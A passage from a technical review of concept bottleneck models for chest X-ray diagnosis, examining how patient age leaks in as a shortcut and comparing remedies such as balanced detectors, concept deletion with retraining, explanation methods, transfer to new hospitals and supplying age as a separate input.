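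The method should help more with markers and drains than with age. In a photo of a bird, the background is separate from the bird, but on a chest X-ray the ribs, blood vessels and lung tissue overlap, so a segment that contains haze also contains signs of age. Image quality also affects every segment. When Dhont and colleagues blacked out everything except the lungs, their networks still relied on the source of the image.

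### Detectors trained on balanced data

One remedy that targets age directly is to match the ages of patients with and without the finding when training each detector. Brown and colleagues' experiment can serve as a test of this remedy because it involved effusion, which a bottleneck might use as a concept. For that one finding, balancing the ages removed nearly all of the disparity without measurably lowering AUROC.

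Balancing usually means discarding images, which could be a problem for rare findings. KnoBo's detectors could probably lose some data without much harm, since they worked almost as well with far fewer reports. But Yang and colleagues did not balance the reports by age, so it is unclear how much of KnoBo's remaining reliance on age balancing would remove. The effect of age on each detector would also have to become very small, because with 150 independent scores, a shift of only 0.05 standard deviations in each would still be enough to identify the age group 62% of the time.

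### Correct findings that reveal age

Even when a model detects every finding perfectly, the findings can reveal a patient's age. Suppose, for illustration, that four findings, such as an enlarged heart and a calcified aorta, are each present in 40% of old patients and 10% of young ones, whether or not they have the disease in question, and that the findings are independent within each age group. In a training set of old sick patients and young healthy ones, the best rule based on these findings is to diagnose the disease if at least one is present. Applied to other patients, this rule would diagnose the disease in about 87% of the old and 34% of the young, whether or not they have it.

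| Patients | Share with at least one finding | Share the rule classifies correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Old and sick (training) | 87% | 87% |
| Young and healthy (training) | 34% | 66% |
| Old and healthy (reversed test) | 87% | 13% |
| Young and sick (reversed test) | 34% | 34% |

Accuracy falls from 76% on a matching test to 24% on a reversed one, even though every concept score is correct. Using yes-or-no scores, image regions or balanced detectors makes no difference, because the detectors have made no mistakes.

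Fixing this requires changing the list of concepts or the final layer. Removing "enlarged heart" from the list is simple, but it would hurt a model that also has to detect cardiac failure. A radiologist can instead forbid the link between an enlarged heart and pneumonia while keeping the one to cardiac failure. KnoBo's sign penalty cannot forbid a link, but XpertCausal uses links chosen by a radiologist, and these did not lower AUROC on the matching test.

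A developer could also train the final layer on a set of sick and healthy patients with similar ages. This should need far fewer patients than retraining a whole network, since the final layer has only a few hundred weights. It still requires some old healthy patients and some young sick ones.

### Separating the causes with artificial data

A reversed test on real X-rays cannot show which of these problems caused a low score, because no one knows the true findings for every patient. *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 123 papers on concept bottlenecks and found that 72 used the bird photographs and only seven used CheXpert. It describes CheXpert's concept labels as noisy, incomplete and partly subjective.

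They therefore built generators that produce images with known concepts. One draws robots of two fictional types, with nine body parts that can each take one of two forms. The researcher sets the rule that links body parts to type and how often each combination appears. The researcher can also add errors to the concept labels or remove some of the labels. The generator can supply the true concepts as a table instead of an image, which eliminates detector errors.

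This would allow a direct comparison for shortcuts. During training, a researcher could make one irrelevant body part common in only one type of robot, as an enlarged heart is more common in old patients. They could also link the robot's colour to its type, with colour standing in for the other signs of age. If a model failed a test with these links reversed even when given the true concepts, the body part would be the cause. If it failed only when given images, the colour must have entered through the detectors' scores.

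A second generator draws Sudoku boards, which are valid only if all 27 rows, columns and blocks are correct. It shows another drawback of yes-or-no scores, because one wrong answer is enough to reject a valid board. If each detector is wrong 1% of the time and the errors are independent, the model rejects 24% of valid boards. A weighted sum of findings is less sensitive to a single error, but a diagnosis that requires several findings at once would have the same weakness.

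## Whether people can find and remove a shortcut through the concepts

A concept bottleneck that still relies on age may at least be easier to repair than an ordinary network, because each of its scores stands for a named concept. A doctor can see which findings led to a diagnosis, or correct a wrong score and have the final layer recalculate that patient's result. A developer can delete a concept and retrain the model, which changes how it diagnoses every later patient. Researchers have tested all three, though rarely on chest X-rays and never with age as the shortcut.

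### Reading the explanation

In Yan and colleagues' method, the explanation for a patient consists of each concept score multiplied by its weight. In the earlier invented example, all three of the healthy older patient's scores had shifted with age.

| Concept | Score | Effect on the log odds of COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|
| Clear lung fields | 0.55 | −2.75 |
| Peripheral ground-glass opacities | 0.55 | +2.20 |
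| Crazy-paving pattern | 0.55 | +1.10 |
| Total | | +0.55 (probability 0.63) |

A doctor who sees clear lungs on the X-ray can tell that something is wrong with this diagnosis, but cannot tell from the table that age is involved. The scores are also hard to judge on their own, because a value of 0.55 is a rescaled similarity, not a probability, and few doctors would know what value to expect for a healthy patient.

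Yan and colleagues added case studies and a human evaluation to their experiments. Human reviewers can judge whether explanations look medically sensible, but to find out whether a doctor would notice a shortcut, researchers need cases where they know the model used one.

Expert judgement has the same limit in XpertXAI, the expert-driven bottleneck that Rafferty and colleagues used as a baseline. A radiologist would probably object if a model counted "unremarkable" as evidence of a collapsed lung. But an enlarged heart looks like a good reason to diagnose cardiac failure, even if the model gave it too much weight because the sick patients in the training data were old.

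### Planted shortcuts in chest X-rays

In *Right for the Wrong Reason*, Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023) trained networks to detect an enlarged heart on CheXpert images. To create a known shortcut, they added an artefact to 0%, 20%, 50%, 80% or 100% of the positive images. The artefact was a hospital tag, a set of bright vertical lines or a slanting obstruction along the bottom of the image. The test images had the same artefact in the same proportion, so AUROC rose with that proportion and came close to 1 when every positive image had the artefact.

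They then compared six ways of mapping the pixels behind a prediction. Their main measure was the share of the artefact's pixels that the map ranked among the most important tenth of the image. If a tag covers 400 pixels and 300 of them are in that tenth, the score is 0.75. A random map would score about 0.1. They counted only images in which adding the artefact had changed the predicted class, to ensure that the network was using it.

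SHAP and Attri-Net did best. SHAP, which estimates how much each region of an image contributes to the prediction, was very good at finding tags but did poorly on the bright lines. Attri-Net is a classifier that produces a map for each disease and bases its diagnosis on those maps. It gave the most balanced results and was the only method to show the bright lines in a form people could interpret. Guided backpropagation, a popular way of making saliency maps, highlighted the artefact about equally whether or not the network relied on it.

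A follow-up, *Attri-Net* (2024), planted the text "CXR-ROOM1" in X-rays with an enlarged heart. The text was clearly visible in the model's overall explanation for that condition. It also appeared faintly in the explanation for oedema, probably because oedema and an enlarged heart often occur together. After the researchers retrained the model with guidance about which parts of the image to use, the text disappeared from the explanation.

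These experiments show that some explanations can expose a shortcut on a chest X-ray. But Attri-Net explains its diagnoses with maps rather than named findings, and Sun and colleagues left tests with human readers to future work. Their measure also works only for artefacts with a definite position. Signs of age appear throughout the bones, heart and soft tissue, so even an accurate map for a network that relies on signs of age could highlight the same places as a map for one that relies on signs of disease.

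### What people notice without a hint

A developer inspecting a real model usually doesn't know what the shortcut is. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied this situation in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, using X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. They added a tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to images in one class. They counted a network as relying on this cue if adding it to images from other classes changed the network's answer to the class with the cue more than 85% of the time. In a normal network, adding the cue did this less than 10% of the time.

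The researchers tested TCAV, among other methods. It measures how strongly a network's prediction depends on a concept the user supplies. When they supplied the tag or the stripes as a concept, TCAV detected that the network relied on it. When they supplied only ordinary clinical concepts, the scores of a network that relied on the tag did not differ significantly from those of a normal one. TCAV failed to detect reliance on the blur even when they tested for it directly.

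Saliency maps, by contrast, gave false alarms. On hand and knee X-rays with a tag, the maps of normal networks had a similarity of 0.41 to 0.63 to a map that highlighted only the tag, while two random images would score well below 0.1. A developer could therefore wrongly conclude that a normal network was using the tag.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend a dog breed classifier for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The table gives the median rating for a classifier that relied on a planted cue.

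| Explanation | Users not warned about possible cues | Users warned |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| Saliency map (SmoothGrad) | 3 | 3 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 |
| Concepts (TCAV) | 3 | 2 |

Explanations made unwarned users somewhat more cautious, but no unwarned group clearly rejected the faulty classifier. Among warned users, only those given concept explanations clearly rejected it. This supports using concepts to confirm a suspicion, provided the suspected cue is one of the concepts. TCAV analyses an ordinary network after training, so the result may not carry over exactly to a bottleneck. However, someone using a bottleneck with no concept for age is in much the same position as the unwarned users.

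### Correcting one patient's scores

Koh and colleagues tested correction on their knee X-rays by replacing the model's predicted grades with the grades recorded in the dataset. Correcting two of the ten findings reduced the typical error from over 0.4 grade points to about 0.3. They corrected the findings in a fixed order, which they had chosen on validation images. On the bird photographs, where they chose the order at random, they needed several groups of corrections to produce a large gain.

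No doctor took part in these experiments. Most of the recorded grades came from a single radiologist, so Koh and colleagues suggest that a radiologist and a model together might outperform either alone. They say it would take careful studies with people to establish this.

The benefit also depended on how the team trained the model. With all ten findings corrected, the independently trained bottleneck did best, because its final layer had learned from true grades. In a jointly trained model that gave the concepts too little weight, correction slightly increased the error, because the final layer had learned from scores that no longer matched the findings. For reasons Koh and colleagues could not explain, correction also helped less when the final layer was a weighted sum, as it is in most chest X-ray bottlenecks, than when it was a small network.

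Correction works well when one score is clearly wrong, as when a detector gives a high score for a bone spur that isn't there. It works badly when the final layer relies on leaked age, because many scores are then each slightly wrong. In the three-concept example above, lowering the score for ground-glass opacities from 0.55 to 0.40 reduces the probability of COVID-19 from 0.63 to 0.49, just enough to change the label. By contrast, the earlier example has 150 independent scores, each 0.2 standard deviations higher in old patients. The table assumes that the final layer labels patients as sick if their total is above the midpoint between the age groups, and shows what happens when a doctor resets some of a healthy old patient's scores to the average for young patients.

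| Scores corrected | Healthy old patients labelled sick |
|---|---|
| 0 | 89% |
| 10 | 86% |
| 50 | 69% |
| 75 | 50% |

A doctor would have to correct half the concept scores to bring the error rate down to 50%. Few would try, since a shift of 0.2 standard deviations is too small to notice in any single score. If the shortcut relies on a finding the patient really has, such as a calcified aorta, the score is right and there is nothing to correct. Corrections also leave the model's weights unchanged, so the next elderly patient will get the same error.

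### Deleting concepts and retraining

Enouen and Galhotra (2025), in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models Through Removal and Retraining*, aim to change the model itself. A user marks the concepts that should not affect the answer, and the program deletes them. A method called CBDebug then retrains the model in three steps.

1. It scores every training image for the deleted concepts. These scores serve as labels for the shortcut, so nobody has to annotate the images.
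2. It gives each image a weight that breaks the link between those scores and the class. To find the weights, it makes a copy of the data with the class labels shuffled and trains a small classifier to tell real pairs of scores and labels from shuffled ones. If η is the estimated probability that a pair is shuffled, the image's weight is η/(1 − η).
3. It alters images that fit the shortcut, mostly those with low weights, by pasting in or blending in pictures of deleted concepts. The class labels stay the same.

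Suppose half the patients in a chest X-ray dataset are sick, and a concept called "aged skeleton" is present in 90% of the sick patients and 10% of the healthy ones. Sick patients with the concept then make up 45% of the data, and healthy patients with it make up 5%. Shuffling the labels would make each group 25%, so the weights are 25/45, or about 0.56, for the sick patients and 25/5, or 5, for the healthy ones. Each healthy patient with an aged skeleton therefore counts nine times as much as a sick one, as in rebalancing by recorded age. The method also fails in the same way if the training set has no healthy patients with the concept.

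Enouen and Galhotra tested two kinds of bottleneck. One, PIP-Net, learns its own concepts and displays them as patches of training images. The other, the post-hoc bottleneck of Yuksekgonul and colleagues, uses phrases as concepts. Six computer science graduate students marked unwanted concepts in both. In a separate experiment, the language model GPT-3.5-turbo judged the phrases.

The shortcut was the background in Waterbirds, an indoor or outdoor scene in MetaShift (cats versus dogs), and gender in CelebA (blond versus dark hair). The table gives worst-group accuracy, the percentage of correct answers in the combination of class and shortcut where the model does worst.

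| Dataset | Concepts, and who marked them | Original | Deletion only | Deletion and ordinary retraining | CBDebug |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Patches, students | 71.9 | 74.4 | 72.5 | 79.4 |
| MetaShift | Patches, students | 52.4 | 55.0 | 53.3 | 57.3 |
| Waterbirds | Phrases, students | 25.8 | 13.9 | 33.2 | 51.9 |
| MetaShift | Phrases, students | 84.5 | 73.9 | 84.4 | 89.3 |
| Waterbirds | Phrases, GPT-3.5 | 25.8 | 2.5 | 38.0 | 58.3 |
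| MetaShift | Phrases, GPT-3.5 | 84.5 | 79.6 | 83.0 | 87.5 |
| CelebA | Phrases, GPT-3.5 | 8.7 | 6.5 | 22.2 | 51.3 |

On a fourth dataset, of skin lesions with artefacts such as rulers and ink marks, CBDebug raised the reported AUROC from 0.39 to 0.58. The AUROC was 0.42 after deletion alone and 0.38 after ordinary retraining.

Deletion alone often made the phrase models worse, because they used only about 10 to 30 concepts and those that remained were often not enough to classify the images. Ordinary retraining tended to bring the shortcut back through other concepts. After users removed background phrases from the Waterbirds model, retraining gave large weights to "water" and "bamboo". CBDebug replaced these with parts of birds, such as "duck-like body".

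The gains are large but uneven. The worst-group accuracies of 51.9% on Waterbirds and 51.3% on CelebA are about what guessing between two classes would give, much like the accuracy of Yan and colleagues' bottleneck on reversed age. The Waterbirds figure had a standard deviation of 16 points across the six students' sessions. On CelebA, average accuracy fell from 76.2% to 68.7%. Reweighting without altered images did slightly better than the full method for the phrase models on Waterbirds and CelebA, so the third step doesn't always help.

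Students also disagreed about what to delete. Pairs who examined the same patch model agreed on 97.9% of the concepts for Waterbirds and 82.4% for MetaShift, but for phrases, agreement was only 51.4% and 44.8%. Radiologists might agree more about chest X-rays, but their decisions would be harder than deciding whether "beach" should help define a waterbird.

CBDebug deletes a concept for the whole task, so it cannot drop an enlarged heart as evidence of pneumonia while keeping it as evidence of cardiac failure, as XpertCausal can. Enouen and Galhotra did not test CBDebug on chest X-rays, so it is unclear how well it would work on them.

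### Letting the program find the unwanted concepts

*Discover and Cure* (Wu, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023) describes DISC, a program that searches for shortcuts automatically. It uses a large bank of concepts such as "bed" and "wrinkle", each illustrated by artificial images. DISC divides the training images into clusters and calculates how each cluster would change the final layer's weights. If some clusters push the model to associate beds with cats and others don't, the influence of "bed" varies widely between clusters, and DISC treats the concept as a likely shortcut. It then blends pictures of beds into the training images of dogs, so that beds no longer predict the class, and repeats the process as training continues.

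Wu and colleagues report that DISC beat the best earlier methods by 7.5% on an object recognition task and 9.6% on skin lesions. Unlike CBDebug, it works with ordinary networks and doesn't need a user to mark concepts. But the user has somewhat less control, which could matter if a doctor wants to keep a concept whose influence varies for good medical reasons.

DISC also needs counterexamples. Wu and colleagues state that if beds appear with cats in every training image, no method of this kind can determine which of the two defines the class. The NIH-age training set has the same problem, so an aged skeleton would look as stable a sign of disease as haze. Blending in pictures of old chests would also risk adding signs of disease.

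### A list that doesn't include age

The Waterbirds users could delete "beach" and "forest" because Enouen and Galhotra had added possible shortcuts to the list of phrases. Chest X-ray lists usually leave such shortcuts out. GPT-4's example phrases in Yan and colleagues' paper cover effusion, oedema, an enlarged heart, consolidation, COVID-19 and normal X-rays, but none mentions age. If age influences the diagnosis, its effect can only appear in the explanation under findings such as haze or blurred heart borders, and users have no "age" entry to delete.

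A developer could add a concept for age, since some signs of age are easy to name, at least in young patients. Hagos et al. (2023), in *Unlearning Spurious Correlations in Chest X-ray Classification*, identify bone growth during adolescence as a notable confounder and study the problem with a COVID-19 X-ray dataset. A phrase such as "immature skeleton" would give this information its own score, and a large weight on that score would be a warning sign that the classifier uses age. A small weight would not rule this out, because the final layer could still get the same information from many other scores. Deleting the phrase would leave those scores in place, so the developer would also have to retrain with something like CBDebug's weights.

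If a hospital has recorded its patients' ages, those records are a more accurate basis for the weights than a concept score. Concepts are more useful for shortcuts nobody has recorded, such as a chest drain or a marker. A model that learns its own patches could display such shortcuts without anyone having listed them. Age would be harder to recognise this way, since a patch of an old patient's rib may look like any other rib.

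## Whether the bottleneck helps on a realistic mix of patients

A fully reversed test is a stress test, because it includes only patients who contradict the pattern in the training data. Real hospitals also see patients who fit the pattern, and these may well be the majority if the disease is more common in old age. A model that uses age will be right about most of them, so the value of a bottleneck depends on how many patients go against the pattern.

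### The break-even share

Let *q* be the share of patients who go against the pattern. A model's overall accuracy is its matching accuracy times (1 − *q*) plus its reversed accuracy times *q*. On the age dataset of Yang and colleagues, the fully trained vision transformer scored 97.4% and 3.2% on the two tests, and KnoBo, their bottleneck, scored 88.8% and 38.8%. They are equally accurate when

97.4(1 − *q*) + 3.2*q* = 88.8(1 − *q*) + 38.8*q*

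This simplifies to 8.6(1 − *q*) = 35.6*q*, so *q* is about 19.5%. KnoBo is more accurate when a larger share of patients goes against the pattern. The same calculation for LSL, which learns from the concept labels but has no bottleneck, gives 37.5%, and KnoBo is more accurate than LSL only below that share.

The table adds a rule that ignores the X-ray and labels patients by age alone. All figures are percentages.

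| Patients against the pattern | Age alone | Vision transformer | KnoBo | LSL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100.0 | 97.4 | 88.8 | 79.8 |
| 10 | 90.0 | 88.0 | 83.8 | 77.2 |
| 20 | 80.0 | 78.6 | 78.8 | 74.6 |
| 30 | 70.0 | 69.1 | 73.8 | 72.0 |
| 40 | 60.0 | 59.7 | 68.8 | 69.4 |
| 50 | 50.0 | 50.3 | 63.8 | 66.8 |

The age rule is more accurate than the transformer until *q* reaches about 45%, and more accurate than KnoBo until *q* reaches about 22%. So wherever the transformer is more accurate than KnoBo, the age rule is more accurate than both, without using the X-ray.

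*q* depends on how common the disease is at each age. If half the patients are old, *q* is the average of the share of old patients who are healthy and the share of young patients who are sick. For a disease that affects 20% of the old and 5% of the young, *q* is (80 + 5)/2, or 42.5%. To bring *q* down to 19.5%, the disease would have to affect something like 75% of the old and 14% of the young. Few single diseases are tied to age that closely. A hospital's patients might come closer to those rates when the task is to detect any abnormality at all, as it is in this dataset.

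Yang and colleagues tested only patients aged 30 or under and 60 or over, so the calculation doesn't cover patients in between. It assumes that a model does equally well on both groups within each test, for instance on healthy old patients and sick young ones. With 500 images per test, chance alone could move the 19.5% by about six points either way, and the 37.5% by about 15.

The largest assumption is that the models are not retrained. Their training data contained no counterexamples, but a hospital where 20% of patients go against the pattern could train on its own records, which would contain many. It could then rebalance the data, which could change the result of the comparison.

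### False alarms among healthy older patients

Average accuracy also doesn't show which patients the errors affect. Suppose the sick patients in the training data were old and the healthy ones were young, and consider two hypothetical clinics, each with 500 old and 500 young patients. At the first, where disease and age are closely linked, 450 of the old patients and 50 of the young ones are sick. At the second, 100 of the old patients and 25 of the young ones are sick. The table shows how many healthy patients each model would label sick.

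| | Vision transformer | KnoBo | LSL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close link: healthy old (of 50) | 48 | 31 | 23 |
| Close link: healthy young (of 450) | 12 | 50 | 91 |
| Close link: accuracy | 88.0% | 83.8% | 77.2% |
| Loose link: healthy old (of 400) | 387 | 245 | 185 |
| Loose link: healthy young (of 475) | 12 | 53 | 96 |
| Loose link: accuracy | 57.4% | 67.6% | 68.8% |

In the first clinic, the transformer has the best accuracy and the fewest false alarms, 60 against KnoBo's 81. But it gives a false alarm to 48 of the 50 healthy old patients. The 97% error rate among these patients barely affects the average because they make up only 5% of the clinic. KnoBo lowers that rate to 61% but gives four times as many false alarms among the young.

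In the second clinic, KnoBo spares 142 healthy old patients a false alarm, but it is still unusable there. A program that called everyone healthy would correctly classify 875 of the 1,000 patients, far more than any of these models. The models were trained on equal numbers of sick and healthy patients, so their cut-offs are too low for a clinic where one patient in eight is sick. A higher cut-off would reduce the false alarms, but a healthy old patient's score would still depend on age.

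### The price on ordinary datasets

A hospital that doesn't know whether its data contain a shortcut will also want to know how much worse a bottleneck performs if there is none. Yang and colleagues tested KnoBo on five X-ray datasets that they split at random and did not deliberately confound.

| Dataset | Test images | Vision transformer | Linear probe | KnoBo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia (Guangzhou) | 624 | 84.6 | 88.6 | 90.1 |
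| COVID-QU | 2,114 | 96.5 | 94.9 | 88.0 |
| NIH-CXR | 2,317 | 66.0 | 68.4 | 66.5 |
| Open-i | 890 | 67.0 | 73.3 | 73.5 |
| VinDr-CXR | 175 | 37.1 | 44.0 | 47.4 |
| Average | | 70.2 | 73.8 | 73.1 |

On average, KnoBo was 0.7 points less accurate than the linear probe and 2.9 points more accurate than the fully trained transformer. Its deficit against the probe was due to COVID-QU, where it trailed by 6.9 points. On the other four datasets, KnoBo averaged 69.4% and the probe 68.6%. That lead is too small to mean much, since KnoBo's advantage on VinDr-CXR, a Vietnamese collection, is a difference of only six patients.

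How much accuracy the bottleneck loses also depends on how good the concept labels are. For skin images, Yang and colleagues had no doctors' reports, so they used descriptions written by GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images. KnoBo averaged 78.1% on the skin images, compared with 82.8% for the probe.

On the four ordinary datasets, the bottleneck of Yan and colleagues averaged 75.6%, roughly matching BioViL's image features at 74.9%. The post-hoc bottleneck averaged 75.4% and the label-free one 73.7%. Adding dropout to the image features had doubled their accuracy on the reversed age test, but it cut their average on these four datasets to 61.2%, a loss that Yan and colleagues' bottleneck avoided.

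Yan and colleagues suggest that concepts did slightly better on two of the datasets because the images contain hidden confounding. This is doubtful, because a random split would leave a hidden shortcut in both the training and test sets, where image features that used it would do better than a method that ignored it. A simpler possibility is that a final layer with fewer inputs overfits the training set less.

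### Where the COVID-QU images come from

Similarly, if COVID-QU contains a shortcut, part of KnoBo's loss on that dataset may come from not using it.

The dataset has four classes: COVID-19, other lung opacity, viral pneumonia and normal. Researchers in Qatar and Bangladesh built it from existing collections and enlarged it over time. *On the Use of Deep Learning for Imaging-Based COVID-19 Detection* describes an early release with 219 COVID-19 images, 1,341 normal ones and 1,345 of viral pneumonia. Its sources included an Italian radiology society, Cohen's collection, the NIH images and the Guangzhou X-rays of children. In *Exploring the Effect of Image Enhancement Techniques on COVID-19 Detection* (2020), the database's creators used 3,616 COVID-19 images, 6,012 of other lung opacity and 8,851 normal ones.

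The viral pneumonia class almost certainly consists of children. According to *Evaluation of deep learning for COVID‐19 diagnosis*, the Guangzhou collection holds 1,345 images of viral pneumonia, the same number as the early release.

After a random split, a network that can distinguish children from adults will therefore label many of these images correctly without detecting any sign of a virus. Some of the normal images may also show children, which would weaken the shortcut. Both bottleneck papers nevertheless use the dataset as an example of data without built-in confounding.

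High scores are easy to get on these images. *Detection of COVID-19 using edge devices by a light-weight convolutional neural network* (Chauhan, Edla and colleagues, 2024) reports 98.91% accuracy on a random split for a network small enough to run on portable devices. Yang and colleagues found that a probe on the features of OpenAI's general-purpose CLIP scored 91.0% on COVID-QU, only four points below their own medical version. On NIH-CXR, where all the images come from one institution, it scored 49.6% and trailed by 19 points. Medical training should have helped more on COVID-QU if high scores there depended on recognising disease.

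This is circumstantial evidence, and KnoBo's 150 questions may also miss real signs of COVID-19. Swapping the sources between training and test, as Dhont and colleagues did with other COVID-19 datasets, would help separate the two explanations. Until someone does that, the 6.9-point drop is an upper limit on how much real diagnostic ability the bottleneck lost on this dataset, and most of it may come from losing a shortcut.

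### What happens at a new hospital

Moving a model to another hospital changes many things at once, but usually less drastically than a reversed test does. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is the largest study of how demographic shortcuts behave after such a move. Its team, which is not the one behind KnoBo, trained 3,456 networks on MIMIC-CXR and tested them on five other collections. None of the networks was a bottleneck.

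They measured how often each network missed disease in different groups of patients, and how well a probe could predict the group from the network's features. At the original hospital, the gaps between patients aged 18–40 and those aged 80–100 reached 30 percentage points. Gaps were larger in networks whose features let the probe predict age better, with correlations of 0.82 for the label "no finding" and 0.81 for an enlarged heart. This relationship was much stronger than the one Brown and colleagues found for effusion on unaltered NIH data. Training methods such as gradient reversal could close the gaps at the original hospital with little loss of AUROC.

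The reduction in gaps did not reliably carry over to other datasets, although higher AUROC tended to. In five of 16 combinations of disease and patient attribute, networks with smaller gaps on the original dataset tended to have larger gaps on other datasets, and in three more the relationship was weak. Age and effusion were an exception, with a correlation of 0.98 between the gaps on the original dataset and those on other datasets.

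Yang, Zhang and colleagues then compared ways to choose a network using only data from the original hospital. Choosing the network whose features were least predictive of the patient's group led to smaller gaps at other hospitals than choosing the one with the smallest gap at the original hospital. A developer could apply this to a bottleneck by training a probe to predict age from the concept scores, then preferring the detectors or list of concepts that make age hardest to predict. This extrapolates from ordinary networks, but it would take little work to try.

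Bottlenecks often take their scores from vision-language models, which have the same problem. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* reports that, across five public datasets, one such model missed disease more often in younger, female and Black patients, and that these gaps were wider than radiologists'. The result for younger patients is consistent with a model treating youth as a sign of health.

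A model's cut-off can also work badly at a new hospital. In *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a network trained on NIH images detected only 0.1% of positive cases in one test on MIMIC-CXR. Across the study, measures that depend on a cut-off fell much more than AUROC. A bottleneck model also uses a cut-off, and its design does not adjust that cut-off for a new hospital.

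### The missing test for bottlenecks

The published evidence on bottlenecks at new hospitals is partial. Yang and colleagues trained KnoBo's concept detectors on Boston patients, and the detectors worked reasonably well on images from Maryland, California and Vietnam. But they trained the final layer on images from the same collections as the test images, so they did not test a finished model at a new hospital. Rafferty and colleagues tested XpertCausal only on MIMIC-CXR. For COVID-19, the Covid-mix test of Yan and colleagues comes closest to a test at a new hospital, because its patients with other pneumonia came from one, but it cannot isolate the effect of age.

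No known study has trained a concept bottleneck to detect COVID-19 at one hospital and tested it on patients of different ages at another. Anyone who runs such a test should also check which data the model was pretrained on. *Beyond Benchmark Scores* (2026), an audit of tuberculosis classifiers, could not use VinDr-CXR as an independent test of one vision-language model because that model had already been trained on it. For the same reason, MIMIC-CXR cannot serve as the outside hospital's data for KnoBo or BioViL.

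*A Generalizable Artificial Intelligence Model for COVID-19 Classification Task* (Zhang, Tie and colleagues, 2022) provides a good test of an ordinary network on real COVID-19 patients. The researchers trained the network on Henry Ford Health patients who had all taken a laboratory test in the same months of 2020. Its AUROC was 0.82 on later patients there, 0.81 on BIMCV, 0.82 at the University of Wisconsin and 0.79 on MIDRC. With training data from only 100 patients, it reached 0.70 to 0.73. Careful selection of patients at a single hospital system therefore achieved good transfer without a bottleneck.

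In all five sets of patients in that study, those without COVID-19 were older on average, by one to six years, which is the reverse of the familiar example of the shortcut. A model that had learned to call older patients positive would misclassify 51% to 57% of these patients, assuming bell-shaped age distributions, equal numbers of infected and uninfected patients, and a cut-off midway between the average ages. That share is far above KnoBo's break-even point with the transformer, although KnoBo's figures come from another task and more extreme ages.

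DeGrave and colleagues warned that testing on another hospital's X-rays can miss a shortcut that both hospitals share. Here the age difference goes in the same direction everywhere, but it is too small to explain much, since age alone would give an AUROC of at most about 0.56 on the outside sets. The study can't show how often healthy older people get a false positive, because Zhang, Tie and colleagues removed X-rays that another network had judged normal. A healthy 75-year-old with clear lungs would therefore not have been in the test. Among the uninfected patients who remained, 5% to 9% received a positive label, but the study doesn't break this figure down by age.

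### Supplying age as a separate input

Using age improves a diagnosis when the link between age and disease holds at the hospital using the model. Age can also help a model read the image, because a normal chest looks different in a toddler than in an adult. Matsuo and colleagues note that models trained only on adults do poorly on children. Yang, Zhang and colleagues argue that if a demographic attribute directly causes a disease, a model should rely on it in proportion to the size of that effect, and that the people who deploy the model should decide whether it may use the attribute when the link is less direct.

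They also found a drawback to forcing equal error rates. For "no finding", networks with smaller gaps in error rates between age groups had larger gaps in calibration, so a predicted probability of 30% could be about right for one age group and wrong for another.

A clinic can avoid much of this conflict by keeping age out of the image score and adding it afterwards. Suppose a model trained on equal numbers of sick and healthy patients, with matching ages, gives an X-ray a probability *r*. Bayes' rule then gives

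odds of disease = (odds of disease at the patient's age) × *r*/(1 − *r*)

If *r* is 0.9, the image multiplies the odds by nine. A young patient from a group in which 2% have the disease then has a 16% probability of having it, and an old patient from a group in which 15% have it has a 61% probability. The doctor can see how much of each result comes from the image and how much from age. The clinic can also update the age rates from its own records when an epidemic changes.

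XpertCausal multiplies the evidence from the findings by an estimate of how common each combination of diseases is. Rafferty and colleagues take that estimate from the whole training set, but a clinic could use a separate estimate for each age group without changing the links between diseases and findings.

Adding age as one more input to the final layer is simpler but riskier. If all the sick training patients are old and all the healthy ones are young, age predicts the label perfectly, and the layer can give it a very large weight while learning little from the findings. Anyone inspecting the layer could see this weight, but changing it to a sensible value would leave a model that had barely learned to diagnose.

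Using a separate disease rate for each age group works only if the image score doesn't already depend on age. For example, if a healthy old patient's score should be 0.3 and 15% of that age group have the disease, the correct probability is 7%. If age information in the image raises the score to 0.6, the probability becomes 21% because age is counted twice. Before using age-specific rates, a clinic should compare image scores across ages, separately for healthy and sick patients. KnoBo's scores would probably fail that check.
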